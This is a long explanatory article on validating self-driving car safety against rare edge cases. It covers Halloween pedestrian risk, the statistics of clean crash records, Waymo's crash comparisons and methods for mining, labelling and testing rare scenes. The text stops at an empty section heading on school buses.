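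The estimate also applies only to conditions like those in the test. A test in Phoenix that ends in September cannot show what a car will encounter in Pittsburgh on Halloween. A count of surprises treats a scraped bumper and a child's death the same. To estimate harm, the validator can add up the severities of the singletons instead of counting them, then divide the total by the test miles.

### From miles to a year of fleet driving

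Rates per mile are hard to judge by intuition. Suppose a car has some kind of dangerous encounter once every 50 million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would expect one in about 4,000 years of driving and would reasonably call the risk negligible.

In March 2026 Waymo gave its fleet's driving as over 4 million miles a week. Its published totals agree with this: the fleet had driven over 170 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and Waymo counted over 270 million by the end of June 2026, which is close to 4 million a week. Over a year that makes 208 million miles, so the fleet would have the encounter

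208 million / 50 million ≈ 4 times a year.

If the car mishandles one such encounter in ten, the fleet has a failure about every two and a half years. A fleet ten times the size would have about four a year, even if each car performed just as well. Koopman attributes recent concern about edge cases to this kind of growth, since more vehicles in more cities encounter more of them. Moving to a new city may also raise the number of edge cases per mile, because the car encounters unfamiliar local customs and events.

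Success percentages need the same conversion. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew that many executives would be comfortable if the standard were 99.9%, but that carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997%. If those figures are read as success rates per mile, a fleet of Waymo's size would have 4,000 failures a week at 99.9% and 120 at 99.997%.

In Koopman's longer-tailed example, such a fleet would meet any particular kind of surprise about once in 480 years, but would have four surprises a week in total. Even if its engineers fixed each kind perfectly the first time it appeared, they would need more than 300 years to halve the surprise rate. If the same four surprises a week came from only 100 kinds, they would halve the rate in about 17 weeks.

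### Halloween and clustering

All these calculations assume that events are spread evenly over time, but encounters with costumed children are not. If a fleet has four in a year, all four may well fall on 31 October. The rate that day would then be one per 137,000 miles, 365 times the yearly average. Because the cars share software, a second child could be at risk before engineers have looked at the recording of the first. A billion test miles spread evenly over the year would include only about 2.7 million on Halloween, and most of those would be in daylight or on streets without trick-or-treaters.

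Deaths of pedestrians hit by human-driven cars show the same clustering, though less sharply. Staples, Yip and Redelmeier (2018), in *Pedestrian Fatalities Associated With Halloween in the United States*, counted 608 pedestrian deaths on 42 Halloween evenings (14.5 an evening) and 851 on 84 comparison evenings (10.1 an evening). The comparison evenings fell one week before and one week after each Halloween, which keeps the day of the week and roughly the season the same. The odds of a pedestrian death were 43% higher on Halloween (95% confidence interval 29% to 59%), which amounts to about four extra deaths a year. Among children aged four to eight, the risk was about ten times as high.

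Other published ratios differ, mostly because they compare different people or different days. *Halloween and Fatal Pedestrian Crashes in the United States*, an earlier analysis by two of the same researchers, Yip and Staples, found an increase of 48%. It counted all pedestrians involved in fatal crashes, including those who survived. Its ratio for ages four to eight was 9.0, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 16, so the widely reported "ten times" is a rough figure from small numbers.

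*Kids' real Halloween danger is traffic* (Ingraham, 2019) reports 54 pedestrian deaths among children under 18 on the Halloweens from 2004 to 2018, about three times the 16 on a typical calendar day. The more-than-double figure in Safe Kids Worldwide's *Halloween Safety* compares 4 to 10 pm on Halloween with the same hours on other days. Both compare Halloween with days from the whole year, including long summer evenings, so the design used by Staples and colleagues isolates the effect of Halloween better.

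British data also show more child casualties between 5 and 7 pm on Halloween than on other types of day, according to *Pediatric Traffic Injuries on Halloween in the United Kingdom* (Hsu, Wiratama and colleagues, 2021). The paper reports that children injured between 5 and 6 pm on Halloween had 34% higher odds of death or serious injury, but this result is weak. It is the only one of eight hourly comparisons to show a clear Halloween effect, so it could easily be due to chance. The paper's tables also contradict each other on whether more boys or girls were hurt.

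These figures don't show that an individual walk is more dangerous on Halloween, because far more children are out. According to Streetsblog USA (2025), about 11% of American children walk or cycle to school on an average day, whereas 28% of families planned to walk their children round the neighbourhood on Halloween. Most children do not usually go out on foot after dark, so evening walking probably increases by much more than those two figures suggest. If ten times as many young children are on the streets, a tenfold rise in deaths leaves the risk per child unchanged. A validator, however, needs the number of encounters per mile driven, which rises whether or not the risk per child does.

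The ratios do not carry over directly to robotaxis, because the death figures reflect both how often cars encounter pedestrians and how often human drivers fail. Only the first is likely to be similar for an automated car. For example, Streetsblog USA also cites a federal estimate that 198 people died on Halloween nights from 2019 to 2023 in crashes involving a driver who had been drinking. A robotaxi cannot be drunk, but it may be worse than a sober human at recognising a child dressed in boxes.

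Halloween has little effect on the yearly total of pedestrian deaths. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA, 2026) projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2025, and four extra deaths are about 0.06% of that. *Children*, a fact sheet from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, records 172 child pedestrian deaths in 2024, or about one every two days. A validator who looked only at annual averages could therefore approve a car that was seriously unsafe on one evening a year. Koopman's list of local events includes other candidates for separate assessment, such as the first day of school and the minutes before university classes start, when students run across a busy road from their buses.

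### The curse of rarity

Rare cases are also hard to learn from, even after a developer has recorded them. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that this difficulty, rather than the shape of the tail, is the central problem. They define the curse as the combination of two facts: safety-critical events are very rare, and driving involves so many variables (weather, road layout, the behaviour of everyone nearby) that most available data contain almost no information about those events.

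A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the network's internal numbers should change to improve its output on each one, and averages the results. This average estimates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network. If a child in boxes appears in one image in a million and each batch has 1,000 images, 999 batches in 1,000 contain no such child, and the adjustments from those batches are noise for the purpose of learning about the child.

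Liu and Feng compare two ways of estimating the gradient. One averages over all the data. The other keeps only the contributions from the critical events, B, and sets the rest to zero. They assume that ordinary data contribute nothing on average to the gradient that matters. Both estimates then have the same expected value, but their variances (a measure of random error) satisfy

variance using all data ≥ 10^r × variance using critical data only,

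where r = −log₁₀ P(B) is the "rarity" of the critical events. If one example in a million is critical, r is 6 and the variance is at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity. Since they define rarity as a logarithm, it means that the variance grows in proportion to one over the probability, so halving the frequency of critical events doubles the bound.

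The inequality also assumes that the individual adjustments are about as large in ordinary scenes as in critical ones. Liu and Feng say this holds approximately at the beginning of training, when the network's numbers are still random. As the network gets better at ordinary scenes, the adjustments from those scenes should shrink, and so should the noise. So the factor of a million is better read as an illustration of the difficulty than as a measurement from a trained car.

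According to Liu and Feng, the usual methods for unbalanced data, such as showing the network rare classes more often, work when common examples outnumber rare ones by up to about 1,000 to one. In safety-critical perception, the ratio often exceeds a million to one. A single wrong label may not matter much, but a sequence of them can be fatal, and such sequences are rarer still. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from. In their 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng estimated that a car as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 100 million miles to record a single fatal crash. They also warned against training on crashes alone, since the network needs near misses to learn what successful avoidance looks like.

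Koopman seems to disagree with Liu and Feng about whether the tail matters, but they are addressing different questions. In both of Koopman's examples, each kind of surprise is very rare, so the curse of rarity applies to both. In the first, the developers know all 100 kinds by the end of testing and can stage or simulate more examples of each, but in the second they do not know what to stage. The shape of the distribution may not be essential for teaching a network about a known rare case, as Liu and Feng say, but it largely determines how much risk remains in cases that nobody has yet found.

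### Evidence for a heavy tail

Koopman has been fairly cautious about whether real surprises are heavy-tailed. The NASA slide that presents the idea is titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and in his abstract for Safe Autonomy he says only that such a distribution "could" defeat the approach of driving, failing and fixing. He is more confident in his 2026 essay, where he says that edge cases "are expected to be" heavy-tailed, though he adds that he is not trying to be mathematically rigorous. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, assumes that scenarios are heavy-tailed when it analyzes why learning gets harder in the tail, so its analysis is not evidence for that assumption, although the assumption may be correct.

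*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) finds heavy tails in a related quantity, the random variation in driving behaviour. In recorded trajectories of human-driven and automated vehicles from several continents, this variation follows a shifted power law, in which extreme deviations are much more common than under a bell curve. The finding is relevant to how often another driver does something extreme. But it describes the size of deviations, whereas Koopman's argument depends on how many different kinds of surprise there are. Sudden braking, for example, could vary enormously in force and still be a single kind of event that one repair would cover.

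The better argument for a heavy tail is that familiar things can combine in unusual ways, as with the yellow raincoat and the hand-held stop sign. Ten features of a scene with ten possible values each allow ten billion arrangements. If the frequency of an arrangement is roughly the product of many separate factors, the frequencies will tend towards a log-normal distribution, with a few common arrangements and a great many rare ones.

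Tech Brew points out that many robotaxi mishaps involve relatively common situations, such as Waymo's difficulties around school buses. Companies evidently still have problems to fix in common situations, and for now those may contribute more risk than the rare cases. Even a heavy tail of rare cases may still add little risk in total. Any fleet's crash record already includes the crashes they caused, which limits how large their total contribution can have been so far, whatever the tail's shape.

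The most direct test would be a developer's own log of how many surprises in each million miles were new and how many were repeats. Even then, the result would apply only to one car and one version of its software. A car that brakes for any solid object in its path, without first classifying it, may handle every costume in the same way, but each of what may be thousands of possible costumes could be a separate surprise for a car that has to recognise the wearer as a pedestrian.

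## What miles driven and crash records can prove

As a fleet drives more miles, its crash record puts a tighter limit on how much total harm rare cases could be causing. But a single kind of rare case can be a very small part of that total.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose a fleet drives *M* miles without a single event of some kind, such as a death. The true rate may still be above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. For a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of a clean record is again exp(−λM). At 95% confidence, a statistician rules out any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is

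λ = −ln(0.05) / M ≈ 3 / M

If a fleet drives 30 million miles without an event, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is at most one event per 10 million miles. This means that a fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without an event, not that there is a 95% chance that the car is safe.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, asked how many miles a driverless fleet would need to match human drivers on deaths. They wrote the same idea in terms of reliability *R*, the chance of getting through one mile without a failure. For confidence *C*, the required number of failure-free miles is

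n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. For that rate and 95% confidence, the formula gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The number of miles required depends on the human death rate used as the benchmark. The federal estimate for the US in 2024 is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles. At the 1994 rate of 1.73, the requirement would have been 173 million.

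Waymo's fleet has now driven about that far. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. At about 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed 275 million about a week later.

Even a clean record of that length would show only that the car was probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock found that a developer would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that a car with a 20% lower death rate is better. Waymo would need more than 50 years to drive that far at its present pace. If a car's death rate were close to the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

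A larger improvement is much easier to demonstrate. If a car's true death rate is a fifth of the 2013 human rate, it has about an 87% chance of being involved in no more than two deaths over 580 million miles, few enough to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the human one. Kalra and Paddock were right that developers could not do this before putting cars on sale or into service. A company already operating thousands of robotaxis can do it within a few years if its cars are that good, but the public is exposed to any risk from the cars while the evidence is being collected.

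### Injury crashes

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the record provides more evidence about them. Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. It bases the estimate on police reports and mileage data, and raises the human figure for injury crashes because people do not report all of them. Clubic gives this correction as 32%.

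On that basis, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian. It also reports these differences as 841, 55 and 86 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 crashes with any injury, compared with about 1,026 expected from human drivers. About three caused serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected, and about six injured a pedestrian, compared with 92 expected.

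Six pedestrian crashes is a small count, compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about two to 13. Even if the human estimate is exactly right, the reduction could therefore be anywhere from 86% to 98%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters.

Waymo's staff chose and built this benchmark, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares police-reported crashes of human drivers with Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had to report incidents no driver would take to the police, such as being struck by the arm of a parking gate. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the car's expensive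 sensors and company name. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

This left 64 crashes in 50 million miles, compared with about 900,000 in 222 billion miles for human drivers in the surrounding urban areas. Both figures exclude freeways. In the table, a ratio below 1 means Waymo had fewer crashes per mile.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
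|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Waymo car hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | Not given |

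The overall result is strong. Seven further crashes have no record of whether anyone was hurt, but even if all seven caused injuries, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 72% below the human one. The reduction is also close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, although Waymo counts more minor injuries and uses a different benchmark. Teoh and colleagues also cite an earlier peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, covering 7.1 million miles, that found a crash rate 55% below the human one.

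Some of the difference may have little to do with how well the software drives. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. The researchers could not match streets or times of day exactly. Human crash rates also include drunk and distracted drivers. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is older and often lacks automatic emergency braking. These objections matter for judging whether Waymo's software drives better than a sober person in a new car. But a city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace some of its current traffic can reasonably use that traffic as the benchmark.

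The precision of the comparison depends mostly on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had. It depends little on Waymo's share of the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, though Infobae also says that this marginal share limits the comparison. The lower rows of the table are uncertain because they rest on one to three crashes, and the zero in the last row is the least informative. At the human rate for these roads, 50 million miles would produce only 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

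### The Dallas crash

Waymo's record is no longer free of fatal crashes. Late on 7 August 2026, a human driver hit a man who was crossing Maple Avenue in Dallas. Police said the impact sent him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to the headline of CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) identifies the first vehicle as an SUV. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* adds that the Waymo car was empty and the man hit its side.

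Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo by late August and reported that Waymo's cars were not considered at fault in any of them. In two of them, human drivers struck empty Waymo cars from behind, one in standstill traffic and one as it slowed to turn into a parking lot.

The number may have risen since. On 16 November a speeding SUV crashed into two Waymo cars waiting at a junction in Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital in critical condition, according to Soha's *SUV phóng nhanh qua ngã tư, đâm văng 2 xe taxi*. If the driver died, the crash would count as a fatal one involving Waymo, even though its cars were standing still.

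A validator can count every fatal crash involving a Waymo car or only those the car caused, but must count human crashes the same way. By late August the fleet had driven roughly 300 million miles. Three fatal crashes over that distance give a rate of 1 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.9. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo's estimated rate is lower, but its interval includes the human figure.

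If the validator counts only crashes that Waymo caused, and accepts that there were none, the upper bound is one per 100 million miles. This shouldn't be compared with the human figure of 2.2, which includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. If human drivers were at fault in half of their crashes, the fair benchmark would be 1.1, only slightly above Waymo's upper bound. Koopman complains of such mismatches in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list. One of his examples is counting only crashes in which the automated car was more than 51% at fault.

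Legal fault also does not show whether a better driver would have avoided the crash. In Denver on 27 August, a driver hit a stopped car and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Both human drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, while the company said its vehicle had yielded to a pedestrian waiting to cross. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely, but if the two drivers were right, phantom braking by the Waymo contributed to the crash.

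A car that did not cause the initial collision can also make the outcome worse. In 2023, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Waymo's competitor Cruise, and the robotaxi dragged her. Investigators in Dallas therefore need to establish both who hit the man first and what the Waymo car did after he hit it.

### What a good average leaves open

Suppose a costumed person comes near a Waymo car once every 100,000 miles. In 270 million miles the fleet would have had 2,700 such encounters. If none ended in a crash, the bound on the failure rate per encounter is 3 / 2,700, or about 0.1%.

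At one encounter per 100,000 miles, a failure rate of about one in a thousand would mean a crash roughly every 90 million miles. If every one of those crashes were fatal, costumed pedestrians alone would add as many deaths per mile as human drivers cause in total. This follows from the formula because 3 / *M* is the same whatever kind of event is missing from the record. The fleet's record on all fatal crashes puts a tighter limit on this extreme case, but it cannot show how well the car handles costumed pedestrians.

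For rarer encounters, the bound is much weaker. If a child in costume steps into the car's path once every 10 million miles, the fleet would have had 27 such encounters. If the cars hit the child in 1% of these encounters, there would be a 76% chance that the fleet had no such collisions so far. If they hit the child in 10%, the chance would be about 6%.

A serious weakness would not show up in the average either. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have injured pedestrians in about 92 crashes over the same distance. If one in a thousand of those crashes involved a costume, and Waymo's car were ten times worse than a human driver in those situations, that would add about one crash to Waymo's six and lower the reported reduction from 93% to 92%. More generally, Koopman says in his mailing-list message that net failure rates leave out risk "hot-spots". Infobae also reports his sharper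 criticism that company safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down edge cases.

The company can learn more than outsiders because it can search its recordings for encounters with costumed people and count near misses as well as crashes. But if it searches by the car's own object labels, it will overlook the encounters it most needs to find, those in which the car labelled a person as a bin or a sign. To find these, human reviewers would have to check a sample of the recordings without relying on the labels.

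A single date is also hard to assess. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drives about 570,000 miles on 31 October. If it had no crashes that day, the upper bound on its crash rate would be about five per million miles. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so one Halloween without crashes would not show that the cars were even as safe as average drivers on an average day.

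### When old miles stop counting

The calculations so far assume a constant failure rate, as the blog Driverless Future pointed out in a 2016 critique of Kalra and Paddock. Waymo has changed its software repeatedly over its 271 million miles. On the strictest view, each version counts as a new driver, and its mileage starts from zero. The fleet would then need to drive for more than a year without an update to reach 275 million miles. If Waymo released new software every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would only be enough to show that the version's death rate was below about ten times the human rate.

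That is too strict, because a new version usually keeps most of the old one's abilities, and engineers can check many of them before release. But an update can fail to do what its developers expect. In late 2025, Waymo released an update to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations now under federal investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists one in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students.

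Crash records are also weaker evidence about safety in new places. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Part of this gap may come from reporting rules, since drivers must report damage above $300 in Arizona but only above $1,000 in California. Even so, the Phoenix figure would have been a poor estimate for San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that result rests on two crashes, which are too few to show much about how the rates compare.

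Freeways were a bigger change, and neither crash comparison covers them. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States and recalled its software. The company said these events caused no collisions or injuries, so a validator who looked only at crashes would have missed the problem. A second recall concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, much like the earlier example of the road worker with a stop sign.

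Traffic also changes even when a car's software doesn't. People start to use new kinds of vehicles, and some pedestrians may step out more boldly once they learn that robotaxis stop for them. The human safety record used for comparison changes too. Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the fall in the US traffic death rate between 1994 and 2013 to better vehicle design, and a robotaxi that is safer than today's average human driver may not be safer than the average human driver in 2035.

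### Why the record still matters

Despite these limits, a large and varied record is the best direct evidence of overall safety. A staged test or simulation contains only what somebody thought to include, whereas a fleet on public roads also meets hazards that nobody foresaw, and meets them roughly as often as they occur. If Waymo's cars have had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about a thousand, the 185 already include any caused by costumes, odd gestures or spilled oil. Anyone who believes that rare cases make these cars more dangerous overall than human drivers has to explain why their record shows fewer injury crashes.

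The trend also suggests that earlier crash records remain relevant after a software update. Studies of different periods have found crash rates 64%, 55% and 68% below the human rate, as the software changed and the service area grew. Teoh and colleagues see this as a sign that Waymo has maintained its level of safety. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls their study some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can outperform people, which seems fair for injury crashes on city streets. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, restricts the conclusion to safety "on a limited scale".

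This conclusion also applies only to Waymo, the one company for which Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates. Other operators publish few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to, so outsiders cannot yet calculate even an average crash rate for most other robotaxis in the United States. Teoh and colleagues recommend that operators report miles by month and place, and that the federal database hold one clear record per crash, since reading every description by hand will not be practical as fleets grow.

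## Collecting rare cases, retraining, and checking that the fix holds

Engineers use a fleet's recordings both to measure how safely it drives and to make it safer. Suppose a robotaxi passes a child dressed in painted cardboard boxes and classifies the child as a bin. The child stays on the pavement, so there is no crash and no report. To fix the error, engineers must first find that moment in the fleet's logs. They then search for similar scenes and label them, adding staged or repeated examples if there are too few. After retraining the model, they test whether it has become worse at anything else, then release it. Waymo recently released fixes for three problems with its cars' behaviour, but two of the problems continued afterwards.

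### Finding the moment in the logs

The easiest way to find rare cases is to look at the car's own behaviour. A program can list every moment when a car braked hard or swerved, or when a human test driver took over. It can also calculate the time to collision, which is the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 15 metres from a child standing in its path, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. The program might flag anything below two seconds.

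Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, describe such measures as simple and widely used, but prone to missing hazards in complicated traffic because they are calculated for pairs of road users and use fixed thresholds. They instead trained a network to score the risk of a whole scene. On one data set, the network would rank a randomly chosen hazardous scene above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 79% of the time. This is good enough to decide which clips human reviewers should watch first, but many hazardous scenes would still rank low.

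Both methods also depend on the car detecting the child. If the car misses the child, the program has no distance to use in its calculation, and an empty robotaxi has no test driver to brake.

Engineers can catch some of these silent misses by running a second model over the same recording and flagging places where its output differs from the first model's. The second model can be larger and slower than the one in the car, and it can use later frames, where the child has turned and both legs are visible, to label the earlier ones correctly. Engineers can also compare sensors, for example by looking for places where lidar detected a solid moving shape but the camera model found nothing.

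Comparing two models' outputs does not reveal mistakes that both models make. Suppose each model misses one costumed child in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same child in one case in a hundred. If they always miss the same children, perhaps because they were trained on the same data, the comparison will flag none of the failures.

Once engineers have one example, they can search for others like it. A network converts every clip in the archive into an embedding, and clips with similar content should get similar embeddings. A common measure of the similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

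similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two clips' embedding vectors point in the same direction. An engineer can rank the archive by similarity to the clip of the child in boxes and watch the top few thousand results. If the network that produces the vectors was trained on text as well as images, the engineer can also search for a phrase such as "person wearing a cardboard box". Some results will match on the wrong thing, such as the street lighting or a pile of boxes left out for recycling. Clips of empty boxes are still worth keeping, because the model also has to learn when a box does not contain a child.

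Scoring clips with a vision-language model doesn't require an initial example. The model rates how difficult or unusual the driving in each clip is, so it can find kinds of scenes that nobody thought to search for.

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a tool called Meteor that combines several of these methods. Mobileye says Meteor finds a failure, proposes an explanation, writes search queries for similar scenes, uses the results to test the explanation, and selects training examples. In Mobileye's example, the model seemed to give too little weight to small, low obstacles that blended into the road.

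The model might miss the child in boxes because it misses people whose legs are hidden. A search for such people would return those in long coats or behind prams. If the model misses them too, that supports the hypothesis. If it detects them all, the cause may instead be the flat painted surfaces, which would call for different training data.

Mobileye says Meteor does not cover combinations of events so rare that they will essentially never recur. Leaving them out is a reasonable use of engineers' time, but they remain part of the residual risk. The company gives no measured results, so outsiders cannot tell how much the tool reduces failures.

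### How two data sets selected their clips

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model scoring in unusual detail. The team, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the robotaxi developer Motional, started with driving logs that Motional's engineers had already filtered. They cut the logs into 30-second clips and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the front-camera video from 1 (normal driving) to 10 (highly challenging or rare). Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% as valid long-tail scenes. The finished data set has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds, each centred on a moment when the car had to make a decision.

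The 81.72% is the share of the model's selections that were right. The experts did not review scenes the model scored at 4 or below, so the figure doesn't account for any rare scenes among them. A team could estimate how many there are by having experts watch a random sample of the low-scoring clips.

Huang and colleagues also required the unusual person, object or event to change what the car did, for example by making it brake or yield. This makes sense for teaching a car to plan, because a costumed child standing on a porch gives little information about when to brake. But the rule would also exclude the clips that a validator looking for perception failures would want most, such as one in which the car drove straight past a child at the kerb because it had not detected them.

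Waymo has published its own long-tail data set, WOD-E2E, for end-to-end driving models. According to Xiong and colleagues, Waymo's team selected 11 kinds of rare scene from 6.4 million miles of logs, including flocks of birds crossing the road and out-of-control motorcycles. The 11 kinds together made up 0.03% of the driving data. Huang and colleagues list the set as 22.3 hours long, compared with about 105 hours for nuReasoning.

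The two data sets also grade driving differently. WOD-E2E compares a model's planned path with paths that human raters have scored, since stopping and steering around an obstacle may both be acceptable. In nuReasoning, a language model labels alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Experts who checked these labels agreed with 76.11% of them. They corrected the mistakes and left out cases that remained ambiguous, which makes the labels cleaner but may remove some of the scenes that are hardest for a car.

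Cases counted as rare in these data sets are still more common than many costumes. A share of 0.03% is about one in 3,300. In the earlier invented example, a child in costume stepped into the road once every 10 million miles, so 6.4 million miles of logs would contain fewer than one such event on average. Recordings from Halloween evening are the first place to look for more examples, but engineers will probably have to stage the rest.

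### Labelling, staging and repeating examples

Labellers need a clear rule for costumes. A child dressed in boxes should be labelled a pedestrian, but an inflatable dinosaur tied down on a lawn should not. If one labeller marks a person in a dinosaur suit as a pedestrian and another chooses "other object", the model will learn from contradictory examples.

Suppose the search finds 50 images of children wearing boxes in an archive of 50 million. As Liu and Feng noted, the usual methods for unbalanced data work up to a ratio of about 1,000 to one, and here the ratio is a million to one. Engineers could oversample the 50 images, showing each one about 1,000 times as often as an ordinary image. The model might then memorise those particular children, or the hedges behind them, without learning what they have in common. It could also detect costumes too often, making the car brake for piles of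 boxes.

Staged examples add new people, costumes and backgrounds, as Google's 2015 exercise did with children and parked cars. To record how a moving car responds when someone steps out in front of it, engineers can use a dummy on a closed track instead of a child. They can also generate scenes by computer, but must check that these resemble real ones closely enough.

### How many costumes count as coverage

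The number of recordings is a poor measure of coverage because recordings of the same costume tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose engineers record *k* costumes *m* times each. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent recordings that would be equally informative:

n = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results for the same costume. It is 1 if the car detects each costume either every time or never, and 0 if one result gives no information about the next. With 50 costumes, 200 recordings of each and ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 recordings give about as much information as 100 independent ones. More recordings of the same 50 costumes would add almost no information, so the engineers should make more costumes.

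Engineers also need to decide which costumes to make, and the Good-Turing estimate can help. Suppose observers note the costumes of 1,000 trick-or-treaters and sort them by their effect on the sensors, so that a cardboard robot and a cardboard Enderman count as the same kind. If 40 kinds appear exactly once, about 4% (40 / 1,000) of the people in costume on such an evening will be wearing a kind that the survey missed. Engineers who stage every kind in the survey can therefore claim about 96% coverage for that place and year. Coverage could fall by the next Halloween if a popular new film inspires new kinds of costume.

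To find out how the car handles the other 4%, the team has to test it on kinds of costume it did not train on. A random split does not do this. Suppose the team films 20 children in box costumes for a minute each at ten images a second, then sets aside a random tenth of the 12,000 images for testing. Nearly every test image will have an almost identical image in the training set, recorded a tenth of a second earlier or later. A model that had only memorised the 20 costumes would get an excellent score. Splitting the images by child is better, but it would still test the model only on box costumes, which it trained on.

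A proper test holds out an entire kind of costume. The engineers train the model on capes, sheets, masks and inflatable suits, test it on boxes, and then repeat this with a different kind left out each time. If the car detects the wearer in all *n* of the kinds held out, the bound used for the crash statistics implies with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 3 / *n* of such kinds. Thirty kinds give a limit of 10%, and it takes 300 to reach 1%. Engineers would struggle to think of 300 kinds that affect the sensors differently, so a claim that the car handles 99% of new kinds would need other evidence. Even the 10% limit is probably optimistic, because the costumes missing from the survey are likely to be stranger than the ones in it.

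The engineers will want to train the released model on boxes as well, so they have to reserve some kinds permanently for testing. Once they have studied and corrected a failure on a reserved kind, that kind no longer tests how the car handles something new, and they need to replace it.

### Testing for regressions

Retraining changes numbers throughout the model, so a model that has learned to detect children in boxes may have become worse at something else, which engineers call a regression. They usually check for this by running the old and new versions on the same recordings and comparing the results. Suppose that, out of 100,000 recorded pedestrians, the new version detects 60 whom the old one missed, but misses 40 whom the old one detected. The net gain of 20 is only just larger than chance would explain, and someone still has to look at the 40 new misses, because they may share a feature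 such as a wheelchair or a dark coat.

The engineers should also test the new version on recordings of empty boxes, to check for phantom braking, and on every problem they have already fixed. These tests should include whole sequences because some failures appear only when the car decides what to do next.

Companies can then release the new version to a few cars first, but this mostly catches common problems. If 1% of Waymo's fleet ran a new version for a week, those cars would drive about 40,000 miles. At the invented rate used earlier, one costumed person near a car every 100,000 miles, they would probably not encounter any.

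### Stopped school buses

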